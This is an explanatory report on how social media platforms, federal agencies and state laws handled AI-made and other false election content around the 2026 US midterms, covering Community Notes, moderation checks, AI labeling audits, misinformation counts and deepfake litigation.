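*US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), published on October 22, examines the policies, public commitments and product features of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. The institute did a similar review in 2024, covering six areas that included staffing, transparency, political advertising and state-affiliated media (Hendrix, 2024, *Assessing Platform Preparedness for the 2024 US Election*). One of the 2024 questions was whether a platform removes or down-ranks false information about how to vote (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024, *US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis*).

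This method is good at finding missing rules but cannot show how well a platform enforces the ones it has. A platform with an excellent policy and nobody to apply it could look better than it is. ISD recognised this in *US Election Platform Preparedness* (2024) and planned separate studies of enforcement.

The 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which every major social media platform had AI built in, whether as a chatbot, an image generator or part of the moderation system. Some features launched only months before the vote. The companies disclosed little about how the features worked, how they had tested them or how far AI had replaced human reviewers.

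Outside researchers could do little to fill the gap, because they could access these systems only if companies let them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to platform data. The United States has no equivalent, and ISD argues that companies therefore have little incentive to give researchers access.

ISD also found that platforms had scaled back fact-checking and trust and safety teams in favour of automated and crowd-sourced systems. It accepts that these systems can handle far more posts than professionals, but calls relying on them as the main safeguard during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". That description is fair for Meta, whose platforms are much larger than X, but a little strong for X itself, where crowd-sourced notes were already running during the 2024 campaign.

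Meta was also automating decisions about its own products. Mullin's letter cites internal documents, reported by NPR in 2025, suggesting that AI could take over up to 90% of the company's privacy and integrity risk assessments. Staff had previously done these assessments before Meta changed an algorithm or a sharing rule. Automating them is riskier than using AI to check single posts, because one wrongly approved change could affect every user's feed.

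### How crowd-sourced notes work

Twitter launched crowd-sourced notes in January 2021, before Musk owned the company. They were first called Birdwatch and later became Community Notes. YouTube started testing its own version in June 2024, and Meta and TikTok announced theirs in 2025.

On X, volunteers write a short correction to a post, and other volunteers rate whether the correction is helpful. It appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

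X does not ask raters about their politics. Its software works out who tends to disagree with whom from their past ratings. In simplified form, it treats each rating as:

**rating = the note's general helpfulness + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's slant)**

It then looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" rating as 0. If everyone in the first camp rates note A helpful and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is −0.5, which give 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second. If 80% of each camp rates note B helpful, its helpfulness is 0.8 and its slant is zero.

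If the first camp supplies 80% of the raters, both notes have 80% approval overall, so a majority vote would treat them the same. The software scores note B much higher because note A's support comes from one side. This makes it hard for a large group of partisans to attach a note to every post they dislike.

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on medical questions. In a *JAMA* study, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Notes on invented accusations against candidates may be less reliable, since such accusations are harder to disprove.

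Coverage is the bigger weakness. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, analysed about 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some of those were surely bad notes, but the agreement rule also holds back accurate notes on subjects that divide the two camps, and elections are among the most divisive.

Notes also tend to arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin et al., 2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X. Once a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

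These figures partly contradict the claim in Mullin's letter that notes "do not stop the spread of the underlying content". The claim is correct about Meta's own actions, since the company does not down-rank a post for having a note. But on X, many users chose not to share a post after seeing the correction. It is unclear whether Meta's users respond the same way. The lawmakers asked Meta for this kind of data, including how much misinformation the notes flag compared with the old fact-checkers.

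### The case for moderating less

Joel Kaplan, then Meta's head of global affairs, announced the January 2025 changes under the title "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". He argued that Meta's systems had become too strict and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been errors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, admitted that Meta would now "catch less bad stuff", but the company expected to take down fewer innocent people's posts. YouTube made a similar argument in 2023, saying that removing claims about the 2020 election could restrict political speech without much reducing real-world harm.

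A company that demands stronger evidence before removing a post will remove fewer legitimate posts but leave up more harmful ones. Wrongful removals are especially damaging just before an election, because a campaign may have no time to appeal.

Wrongful removals continued after platforms loosened their rules. On October 17, during a push for early voting, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, for several hours. Meta blamed a mistake and denied interfering deliberately, according to McSherry's *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (2026). Three days later, the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, issued a statement about Meta's handling of the No Kings account and of elections in Brazil.

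The Board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the error. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), it asked why the account was not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent civic and political accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. It also criticised Meta for using fraud rules against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, without sending the case to specialists.

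McSherry writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has long criticised platforms for removing too much. She argues that moderation at this scale can never be perfect, meaning balanced, targeted, transparent and fast, with quick appeals. She thinks powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close, especially when people need good information to take part in politics.

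This is a sensible standard, and the No Kings case shows what it might require. No company can check every political post by hand, but Meta could have had a person review a major political account before suspending it during early voting. That would cost little and would protect speech. A few specialists could do this work and also review a fake video of a Senate candidate once it started to spread. More human review of the most important cases reduces both wrongful suspensions and missed fakes, so the choice between free speech and election protection is less stark than Meta implied in its announcement.

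### What happened to the federal election teams

In 2024, US intelligence officials regularly briefed the public on foreign attempts to manipulate voters and warned about deepfake videos that spread lies about Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinated this work. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, scaled the centre back in 2025 and moved its work to other parts of the office, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*.

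The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence, and the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which had coordinated responses to foreign propaganda. According to the Brennan Center, CISA reportedly lost more than a dozen employees who monitored foreign disinformation about elections.

CISA's work with the states shrank too. In September 2025 it told California it was leaving a task force that supported county election offices, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). California officials said the change had deprived election offices across the country of a "critical federal partnership". By May 2026, state and local officials were reporting that CISA no longer gave them the training and information it had offered since 2018, according to a letter from Warner to the Homeland Security secretary described in MeriTalk's *Warner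 warns of CISA election security cuts ahead of midterms* (2026).

The administration's budget proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would go further and eliminate CISA's election security programme, including its dedicated advisers to the states, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026). In September, two Democrats who oversee federal elections asked why the administration had not distributed election security money as Congress had directed (McLaughlin, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*, 2026).

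Some federal work continued. According to Nextgov/FCW's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026), ODNI named two officials in May to lead its work on election threats, although its annual threat assessment had just left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade. The National Security Agency told CNN that it had named an election lead. According to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, CISA promised on a call with state officials to assess the physical and digital security of election offices that asked. One source on the call appreciated the offer but said officials had already made their own plans to fill the gaps.

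Federal preparations were still late. According to a letter Senator Mark Warner (2026) published in June, ODNI's election preparations were "still in their infancy", and the FBI and CISA had not given senators the briefings they had requested. Jay Clayton, who later replaced Gabbard, arranged the October briefing on Russia. That month Trump also put him in charge of a new AI task force (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the person coordinating intelligence on election threats took on a second large job weeks before the vote.

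Many state officials also no longer trusted the federal government. *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* (Gross, 2025) reports that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, did not notify CISA when Iranian hackers replaced candidates' photographs on a state website with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini in June 2025. The FBI's raid on a Georgia election office added to the suspicion. *States' mistrust of Trump's fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* (Lyngaas and Perez) reports that some federal officials feared states would now distrust even routine FBI offers of help, giving foreign governments an opening.

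Republicans justified the cuts by arguing that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's efforts against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' speech. Senator Ted Cruz said in a September 2025 hearing that the Biden administration had used CISA to "strong arm" social media companies into acting against speech protected by the First Amendment. Senators Warner and Alex Padilla suggested in a letter that Gabbard might have stopped intelligence reporting on election threats, but ODNI disputed the letter's facts, according to Defense One (2025).

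Concern about government pressure on platforms is legitimate, since a company may find it hard to refuse an agency that has power over it. That is a reason to limit what officials can ask platforms to do about Americans' posts, but not a reason for CISA to stop training county election staff or for the government to stop telling the public when a video comes from Russia. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Gross that countering foreign interference is different from policing legitimate speech.

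The federal cuts probably mattered less for AI disinformation than for hacking. Much of CISA's help had gone to securing networks and buildings, which would not have slowed a fake video on X. The more relevant losses were public warnings and information sharing with platforms. Less than three weeks before the vote, sources described weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

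### What lawmakers asked the companies to do

With fewer federal staff to press the platforms, members of Congress and civil society groups wrote to them directly. In March, Senator Mark Warner (2026) sent 17 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and TikTok, a list of measures for finding and countering manipulated media. In June, a coalition of organisations warned in a letter that redrawn districts had left voters unsure where and how to vote, making false information about voting more dangerous (Verified Voting, *A Call to Tech Companies*, 2026).

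The most detailed letter was the one Mullin and colleagues sent to Meta on August 17. They called the company's approach to the midterms "inadequate" and asked for answers to nine questions by September 18. The lawmakers wanted to know how Meta's election staff and budget compared with 2020 and 2024, how quickly it removed deepfakes of candidates, and whether election officials still had a dedicated way to report false posts about voting.

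The lawmakers pointed out that Meta's published election policies dealt mainly with paid advertising, leaving it unclear which rules applied to an ordinary user's deepfake of a candidate. As an example of the danger, they cited "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer whom a medical student in India had invented with AI tools. The account gained millions of views before Instagram removed it. The accompanying press release, Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026), adds that Meta had recently launched, then withdrawn, a tool for making deepfakes from users' likenesses without their consent.

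In one of their nine questions, the lawmakers asked whether advertisers had to disclose misleading AI-made sounds or images in political ads. Meta had already introduced a disclosure rule in January 2024, so asking how often it enforced the rule would have been more useful.

In October, senior Democrats on intelligence and election oversight accused technology companies of "backsliding" and asked them to strengthen safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The next day, Warner told reporters he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest companies about their promise to remove or clearly label AI-made election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said, according to *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake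 promises* (Belmore, 2026).

"Backsliding" fairly describes Meta, X and YouTube's record on fact-checking, staff and rules about false election claims. The term fits TikTok poorly, and it doesn't account for the AI labels and disclosure rules introduced since 2020. Warner's verdict is harder to assess because outsiders would need better access to platform data to calculate what share of fakes the companies removed or labelled.

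Only Democrats sent the August and October letters, and they could not compel answers because they were in the minority in both chambers. That changes on January 3, 2027, when their party takes control of the House and Senate and gains subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists platforms and elections among the subjects that members have said they plan to investigate.

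## Why do false AI-made posts get past moderation and labels?

Even with larger teams and stricter rules, platforms would still have missed some false posts in 2026. Moderation works best on material that somebody has already identified, and AI tools make it easy to produce new material.

### The checks a post goes through

Platforms keep the details of their systems secret, but most large ones use some version of five checks:

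1. Software compares the post with known material. It turns each image or video into a short code, called a hash, and looks for that code on a list of files the platform has already banned. Good hashes survive cropping and compression, so this is a cheap way to catch copies. It misses anything new.
2. Classifiers, which are models trained on past decisions, estimate how likely the post is to break a rule. They do well with spam and nudity, where one case looks much like the next. They do badly with false accusations, because nothing in the video shows whether the event happened.
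3. Users report posts. They notice things that software overlooks, but only after the post has reached them, and people who believe a false story have no reason to report it. Some also report true posts they dislike.
4. Human reviewers examine some of the posts that software or users have flagged. They can recognise satire and look up a claim, but they are few and slow, and most posts never reach them.
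5. The platform also checks accounts. An account's age, its internet connection and its habit of posting at the same moment as others can expose a network even when each post looks innocent. This misses the real people who repost the network's material.

Platforms sometimes check accounts after a tip from outside. In February 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported on YouTube channels full of AI-made court cases with fake lawyers and verdicts. YouTube then banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money. TikTok, by contrast, was testing software to find and remove accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*.

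The fake accusation against James Talarico shows how a post can get past moderation. The video was new, so hash matching could not catch it, and a classifier would have detected only a man talking calmly to a camera. The best clue was the account, which was a month old and used a stolen identity. X's failure to remove the copies is harder to excuse because hash matching is designed to find copies, although some may have been news reports or debunkings that included the clip.

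Many false posts stay up because they break no platform rule. Even when users have attached a correction to a post, X removes or labels it only if it violates one of the company's own policies, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

### Can an operator just keep trying?

Frances Haugen's explanation, in the remarks Xinhua quoted, was that "you can just keep tweaking the post a little bit each time". The arithmetic is on her side if each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose a filter catches 95% of false posts. The chance that it catches every one of *n* versions is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

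**chance that at least one version passes = 1 − 0.95ⁿ**

A single version has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one version passes is 64% with 20 versions and 99% with 100.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one version will usually catch another that differs by a few words or a slight crop. If 100 versions consist of five designs with 20 near-copies each, and the filter treats near-copies alike, the operator effectively has only five attempts and a 23% chance of success.

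Attempts are also linked when they come from the same account. If the platform suspends an account the third time it catches a post, each account has only a 14% chance of getting anything through, and the operator needs about seven accounts to get back to 64%. AI has lowered the cost of accounts less than the cost of most other things the operator needs. If the platform discovers that the same operator runs all seven, it can also suspend them all at once.

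But if a filter gives near-copies the same result, an operator who finds a version it misses can post many more like it until the platform notices. Haugen's remark better describes a search for such a gap than repeated luck.

The 95% is only an illustration, and outsiders rarely learn the real figure. Researchers can estimate it by submitting false material and counting what gets through. When they did this with advertisements before the 2022 midterms, TikTok approved 90% of those containing election misinformation, including some with the wrong election date, according to AllSides' *‘We risk another crisis’* (2022). TikTok banned political advertising, so it should have rejected these ads whether they were true or false. At that rate, two independent attempts would give an operator a 99% chance of getting at least one ad through, with hardly any need to alter it. The test is four years old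 and is weak evidence of how TikTok handled ordinary posts in 2026.

### Where labels get lost

Labels are meant to tell viewers which of the posts that stay up were made by AI. To identify those posts, a platform can read provenance data in the file, such as a C2PA record, look for an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, or run detection software on the image itself. Each method can fail at several points before the post reaches the viewer's screen.

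| Stage | C2PA record | Invisible watermark | Detection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool makes the file | Some tools add none | Some tools add none | Needs no mark |
| Someone copies or edits it | A screenshot removes it | Often survives, but a determined person can remove it | Edits and compression make errors more likely |
| Someone uploads it | The platform may strip it out | The platform needs the right detector | The platform may not run it |
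| The platform displays it | It may read the record but show no label | Same problem | False alarms make automatic labels risky |

Labeling can fail at the first step, even at a company that supports the C2PA standard. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to images and videos made on its meta.ai site, though Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

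The embedded record can also be lost when a file is uploaded. *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers from the video ad seller Billo, says most distribution systems still strip it. Platforms must then rely on their own detection for much of the labeling. TikTok, for example, combines creators' disclosures, C2PA records, its own invisible watermarks and detection models. Even when the record survives, viewers may not see the information. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

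A label on screen can still be easy to miss. Ken Paxton's ad with the crayon and the Bible carried a small disclaimer that AI had generated some of the video, according to *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026). The problem extends beyond AI. One false story before the midterms claimed that Pennsylvania officials had ordered election workers to destroy Trump ballots. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that it began on a Facebook page that described its owner as a comedian, then spread to other platforms without that description, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

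Detection software avoids these problems because it doesn't need a mark. When a fake news clip claimed that Troy Jackson, a Maine Democrat, had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe, Hive's detector rated the audio 99.1% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories did not rely on that score and also had a statement from the television station's general manager that the station had never made or aired the clip. That statement is better evidence and would have exposed the fake even if a person had read the script.

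Detectors miss some AI-made content and flag some real content as fake. A study by Gökberk Erol and colleagues, described in CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), found that detectors had moderate to high success rates but also produced false positives, and that none was fully reliable. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled all but one of them. Silverman (2026) reports in *Briefing* that Full Fact found at least five likely false positives when it ran photographs posted by British politicians through Google's SynthID detector, and that Google then rushed out updates.

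Even a small error rate matters when a platform checks everything. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 images are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 950 AI-made images and 990 genuine ones, so more than half its labels would be wrong. The share of wrong labels falls as AI-made images become more common. But a platform that labels a candidate's real photograph as AI during a campaign misinforms voters, which is a good reason for caution about automatic labels.

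### How often platforms label AI-made posts

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI content by making images and videos with AI, posting them and checking for a label. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share of AI images, at 55%. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own tool.

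The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to put C2PA in place "tomorrow" and lack only the will. If three platforms can label every item from one company, the low scores elsewhere reflect companies' choices more than a technical limit.

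These rates are probably too optimistic for election fakes. The second audit used tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, but someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a model that adds no mark or remove the mark before posting. The audits also left out X and Facebook. Both audits were done before California's law on marking AI images took effect in August, so labelling may have improved by the election.

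TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated by July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many AI-made videos went unlabelled.

### What NewsGuard counted

NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* was the fullest count of false claims about the midterms. According to EconoTimes, it had recorded 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms by October 26, and it also listed more than 256 social media accounts, 64 websites and 24 segments on national cable news. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims started there.

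A week earlier, the tracker listed 382 appearances of 27 claims. The number of appearances rose by 13% in a week, which could mean that more falsehoods were circulating as the vote approached, that NewsGuard's staff had found more of the existing ones, or both.

NewsGuard does not say that AI produced all of these claims. Some plainly needed no AI, such as a conservative commentator's written claim that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification.

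NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false posts it examined on X had no Community Note correcting them and only 13 did, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The article, written by AFP, gave no sample size, but the two figures fit a sample of about 188 posts. Posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went unflagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Musk, who had 241.5 million followers, had promoted at least four of the claims, and none of those posts had a note.

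Notes also seem less effective on posts like these. EconoTimes describes a *Nature Communications* study of more than 237,000 chains of reposts on X between 2022 and 2024. Displaying a note cut later spread by 61% on average, but the effect was weaker for political posts and posts from high-profile accounts, which matter most in an election.

### Why nobody can give a total

To measure AI-made election disinformation, a researcher would need to see a platform's posts, identify the ones AI made, decide which of those were knowingly false, and divide the result by a total, such as all political posts or all views.

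The first step already fails because American platforms give researchers little access. According to Meta's Oversight Board, for example, the company promised to publish data about its crowd-sourced notes "on par" with X's, but the page it offers links to only about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found a fuller data feed behind that page and collected 6,519 notes from the month before the election. An AI model sorted them by topic, and Mantzarlis agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked by hand.

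About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, concerned US politics, or roughly 54 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to correct. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. The feed contained only notes that users had rated helpful, so even this unusually good dataset doesn't show how many corrections users proposed or how many false posts had no correction.

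Unreliable detectors make the second step difficult. One alternative is to count the claims that fact-checkers have examined. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that AI was involved in 1,229 (32%) of the 3,876 claims that fact-checkers around the world debunked between January and late July. But fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and striking deepfakes are attractive choices, so the true share of false claims that involve AI could be quite different.

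There is no agreed denominator for calculating how common misinformation is. Before the 2022 midterms, NewsGuard's researchers ran a set of political searches and found misinformation in about one in five of the YouTube videos returned, with a higher rate on the smaller platform Rumble (Fortune, 2022). Repeating the same searches every two years would show a trend. The 2026 tracker counts appearances, which helps follow a particular rumour but doesn't give a rate.

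NewsGuard did count websites in three elections:

| Period | What NewsGuard counted | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the 2020 US vote | Sites spreading voting misinformation | 166 |
| Up to April 2024 | Sites spreading 27 false claims about elections in several countries | 115 |
| Up to October 26, 2026 | Sites in the midterm tracker | 64 |

The two earlier counts come from Howard, Vercellone and colleagues (2024). The table doesn't establish that election misinformation is falling, even though the three counts suggest it, because they cover different periods and countries, and false claims may have moved from websites to social media. The table also doesn't support the idea that 2026 was the worst year on record.

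"Unprecedented" could mean that voters saw more AI-made falsehoods than in any earlier midterms. That is almost certainly true but not very informative, since ChatGPT did not exist when Americans voted in November 2022. The word could also mean that voters saw more falsehoods overall, but nobody has the data to show that. AI could have replaced older ways of making the same lies without adding to the total. This second meaning is more alarming, and it is the one a reader is likely to take from a phrase like "flooding voters' feeds".

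### Does product design matter more than content rules?

Alexander Corbeil and Leah Ferentinos argue that platforms shouldn't start by asking which posts to ban. How a false claim spreads depends on how the platform distributes posts, which formats it offers, how users respond, how accounts establish credibility and how people make money from attention. A clip can spread very quickly on a service that recommends videos to strangers, even if its maker has no followers, while on a service built around following people it usually needs somebody well known to share it.

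Their main example is a video from October 31, 2024, that appeared to show a voting machine in Kentucky switching a vote from Trump to Harris. It reached 6.1 million views on TikTok. The podcaster Joe Rogan reposted it on X and asked whether it showed a broken machine or fraud, and his post brought millions more views. Versions in English and Spanish appeared on Facebook and Instagram, and the claim reached Threads within a day. Officials found no evidence of vote switching, and the voter had cast the ballot she intended.

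This case is good evidence that how a post is distributed can matter more than whether it is fake. The recording was real, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged it. A ban on false claims would not have helped much at first either, because nobody yet knew what had happened and Rogan had only asked a question.

The Talarico video also fits this argument. Corbeil and Ferentinos report that the original post attracted little attention for 12 hours, until larger verified accounts shared it. During that time, X could have suspended the month-old account that posted it with almost no downside. Even afterward, X could have stopped recommending the account's accusation to strangers until someone had reviewed it.

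Haugen argues that the real danger of social media is the way companies design their platforms, not bad speech, according to Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026). This suggests that her remark about tweaking posts was not a call for better filters alone. If some false posts will always get through, it makes sense to work on limiting how far they spread.

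Slowing the spread of sudden, unverified accusations from new accounts would also slow genuine whistleblowers who had just joined. Someone still has to decide which posts to hold back, and users find reduced reach harder to notice and appeal against than removal. Corbeil and Ferentinos accept that no type of platform is inherently safer, since a recommendation feed that spreads a rumour can also spread polling-place information to millions of people. Their evidence comes from cases rather than experiments that changed a platform's design and measured the result. Only the platforms could run those experiments at full scale, and they have little obligation to publish what they find.

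## What did the law require of AI-made election material?

No federal law in 2026 required campaigns to label AI-generated ads or barred them from making an opponent appear to say things they never said. Most states had their own rules, so a campaign's obligations depended on where its ad ran. Judges had blocked some of those rules before the campaign began, and in September one group of advertisers won protection from Montana's rules.

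### Federal rules and the fake Biden calls

Congress has discussed election deepfakes for years without setting a national standard, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Its first deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent. House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won the chamber, and they did win it. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns meanwhile had to work with older rules written for other problems.

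One of those older rules, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts automated calls that use artificial or recorded voices. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before making one to a mobile phone. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, ruled that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act.

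The ruling covers how a message is delivered, regardless of whether it is true, so it does not apply to a fake Biden video on X. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a separate law against disguising the number a call comes from. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

In 2024, the FCC proposed that broadcasters announce when a political ad contained AI-made material. Federal law still did not regulate such ads in June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley.

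In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, turned down a petition for a rule on AI ads. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology used. That ban is aimed at candidates who falsely claim to speak for an opponent, and at people who pretend to represent a candidate while raising money. It is hard to apply to an attack ad that names its sponsor, even if the ad shows the opponent saying something they never said.

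Some federal politicians also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI models for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). A proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted laws that apply generally, though the exemption might not have covered a law written specifically about deepfakes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. However, private plaintiffs brought all the suits against the California, Minnesota and Montana election laws.

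### Bans and labels in the states

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Axios. Courts had permanently blocked laws in two more states, California and Hawaii. Minnesota and Texas banned political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland banned them all year. The other 26 states required disclosure. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as a state with a ban, which would leave 25 states in the disclosure group.

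Of the first 20 states to pass laws on election deepfakes, 17 required labels, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Requiring a label restricts speech less than a ban does, so a state can defend it more easily in court.

Most disclosure laws apply only in the 90 days before an election, and some prescribe the disclosure's wording and type size. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the AI tool and give the date and time of creation. MultiState found that the laws typically exempt news organisations, platforms and anything a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can act.

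The count treats California as a state without a working law, which is slightly misleading. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, the state's AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose when they have generated or substantially altered an ad with AI. The lawsuits over California's other two deepfake laws did not challenge AB 2355.

### How Minnesota's ban works

Minnesota has one of the strictest laws. It applies to anyone who shares a deepfake or signs a contract to share one, so it covers ordinary users as well as campaigns. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, sets out the main conditions:

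1. The item is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct that never happened.
2. The person depicted did not consent.
3. Whoever shared it meant to injure a candidate or influence the result.
4. They shared it during a restricted period. The 2023 law set this at 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment brought in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the time after absentee voting starts.

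The person must also have known the item was a deepfake or, in the 2023 wording, should reasonably have known. FindLaw describes the current test as reckless disregard, which is harder to prove. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

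If a Minnesota campaign had posted a lifelike fake video in late October of its opponent admitting to taking bribes, the video would have met every condition in the statute. A small "made with AI" label might not have protected the campaign, because the statute has no exception for labelled material. It also has no express exception for parody, so satire falls outside the law only if a reasonable person would not take it for real.

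### The free-speech and platform-immunity challenges

Much of the litigation stems from one video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated campaign ad in which Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a law against such videos. Kohls later sued both California and Minnesota.

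| Law | What it did | Where it stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Banned deceptive AI-made election material | Struck down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Made large platforms remove or label deepfakes | Unenforceable against X and Rumble since August 2025; California had appealed |
| Minnesota's ban | Made sharing election deepfakes a crime | In force, with no ruling on whether it is constitutional |
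| Montana SB 25 | Required disclosure on deepfakes of candidates | Blocked for one group and its treasurer only |

Under the First Amendment, when a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts as little speech as possible. California's deepfake law, AB 2839, applied for 120 days before an election. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire, and struck it down in August 2025. "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content," he wrote, as Barth (2025) reported in *Babylon Bee Gets Last Laugh, Federal Judge Finds CA ‘Deepfake’ Law Unconstitutional*.

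California's AB 2655 gave platforms 36 hours to respond when a user reported a deepfake, and the state could sue a platform whose response it considered inadequate. The law covered false depictions of candidates, election officials and elected officials, and Mendez counted at least 866 candidates in the 2026 cycle alone. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 overrides the state law.

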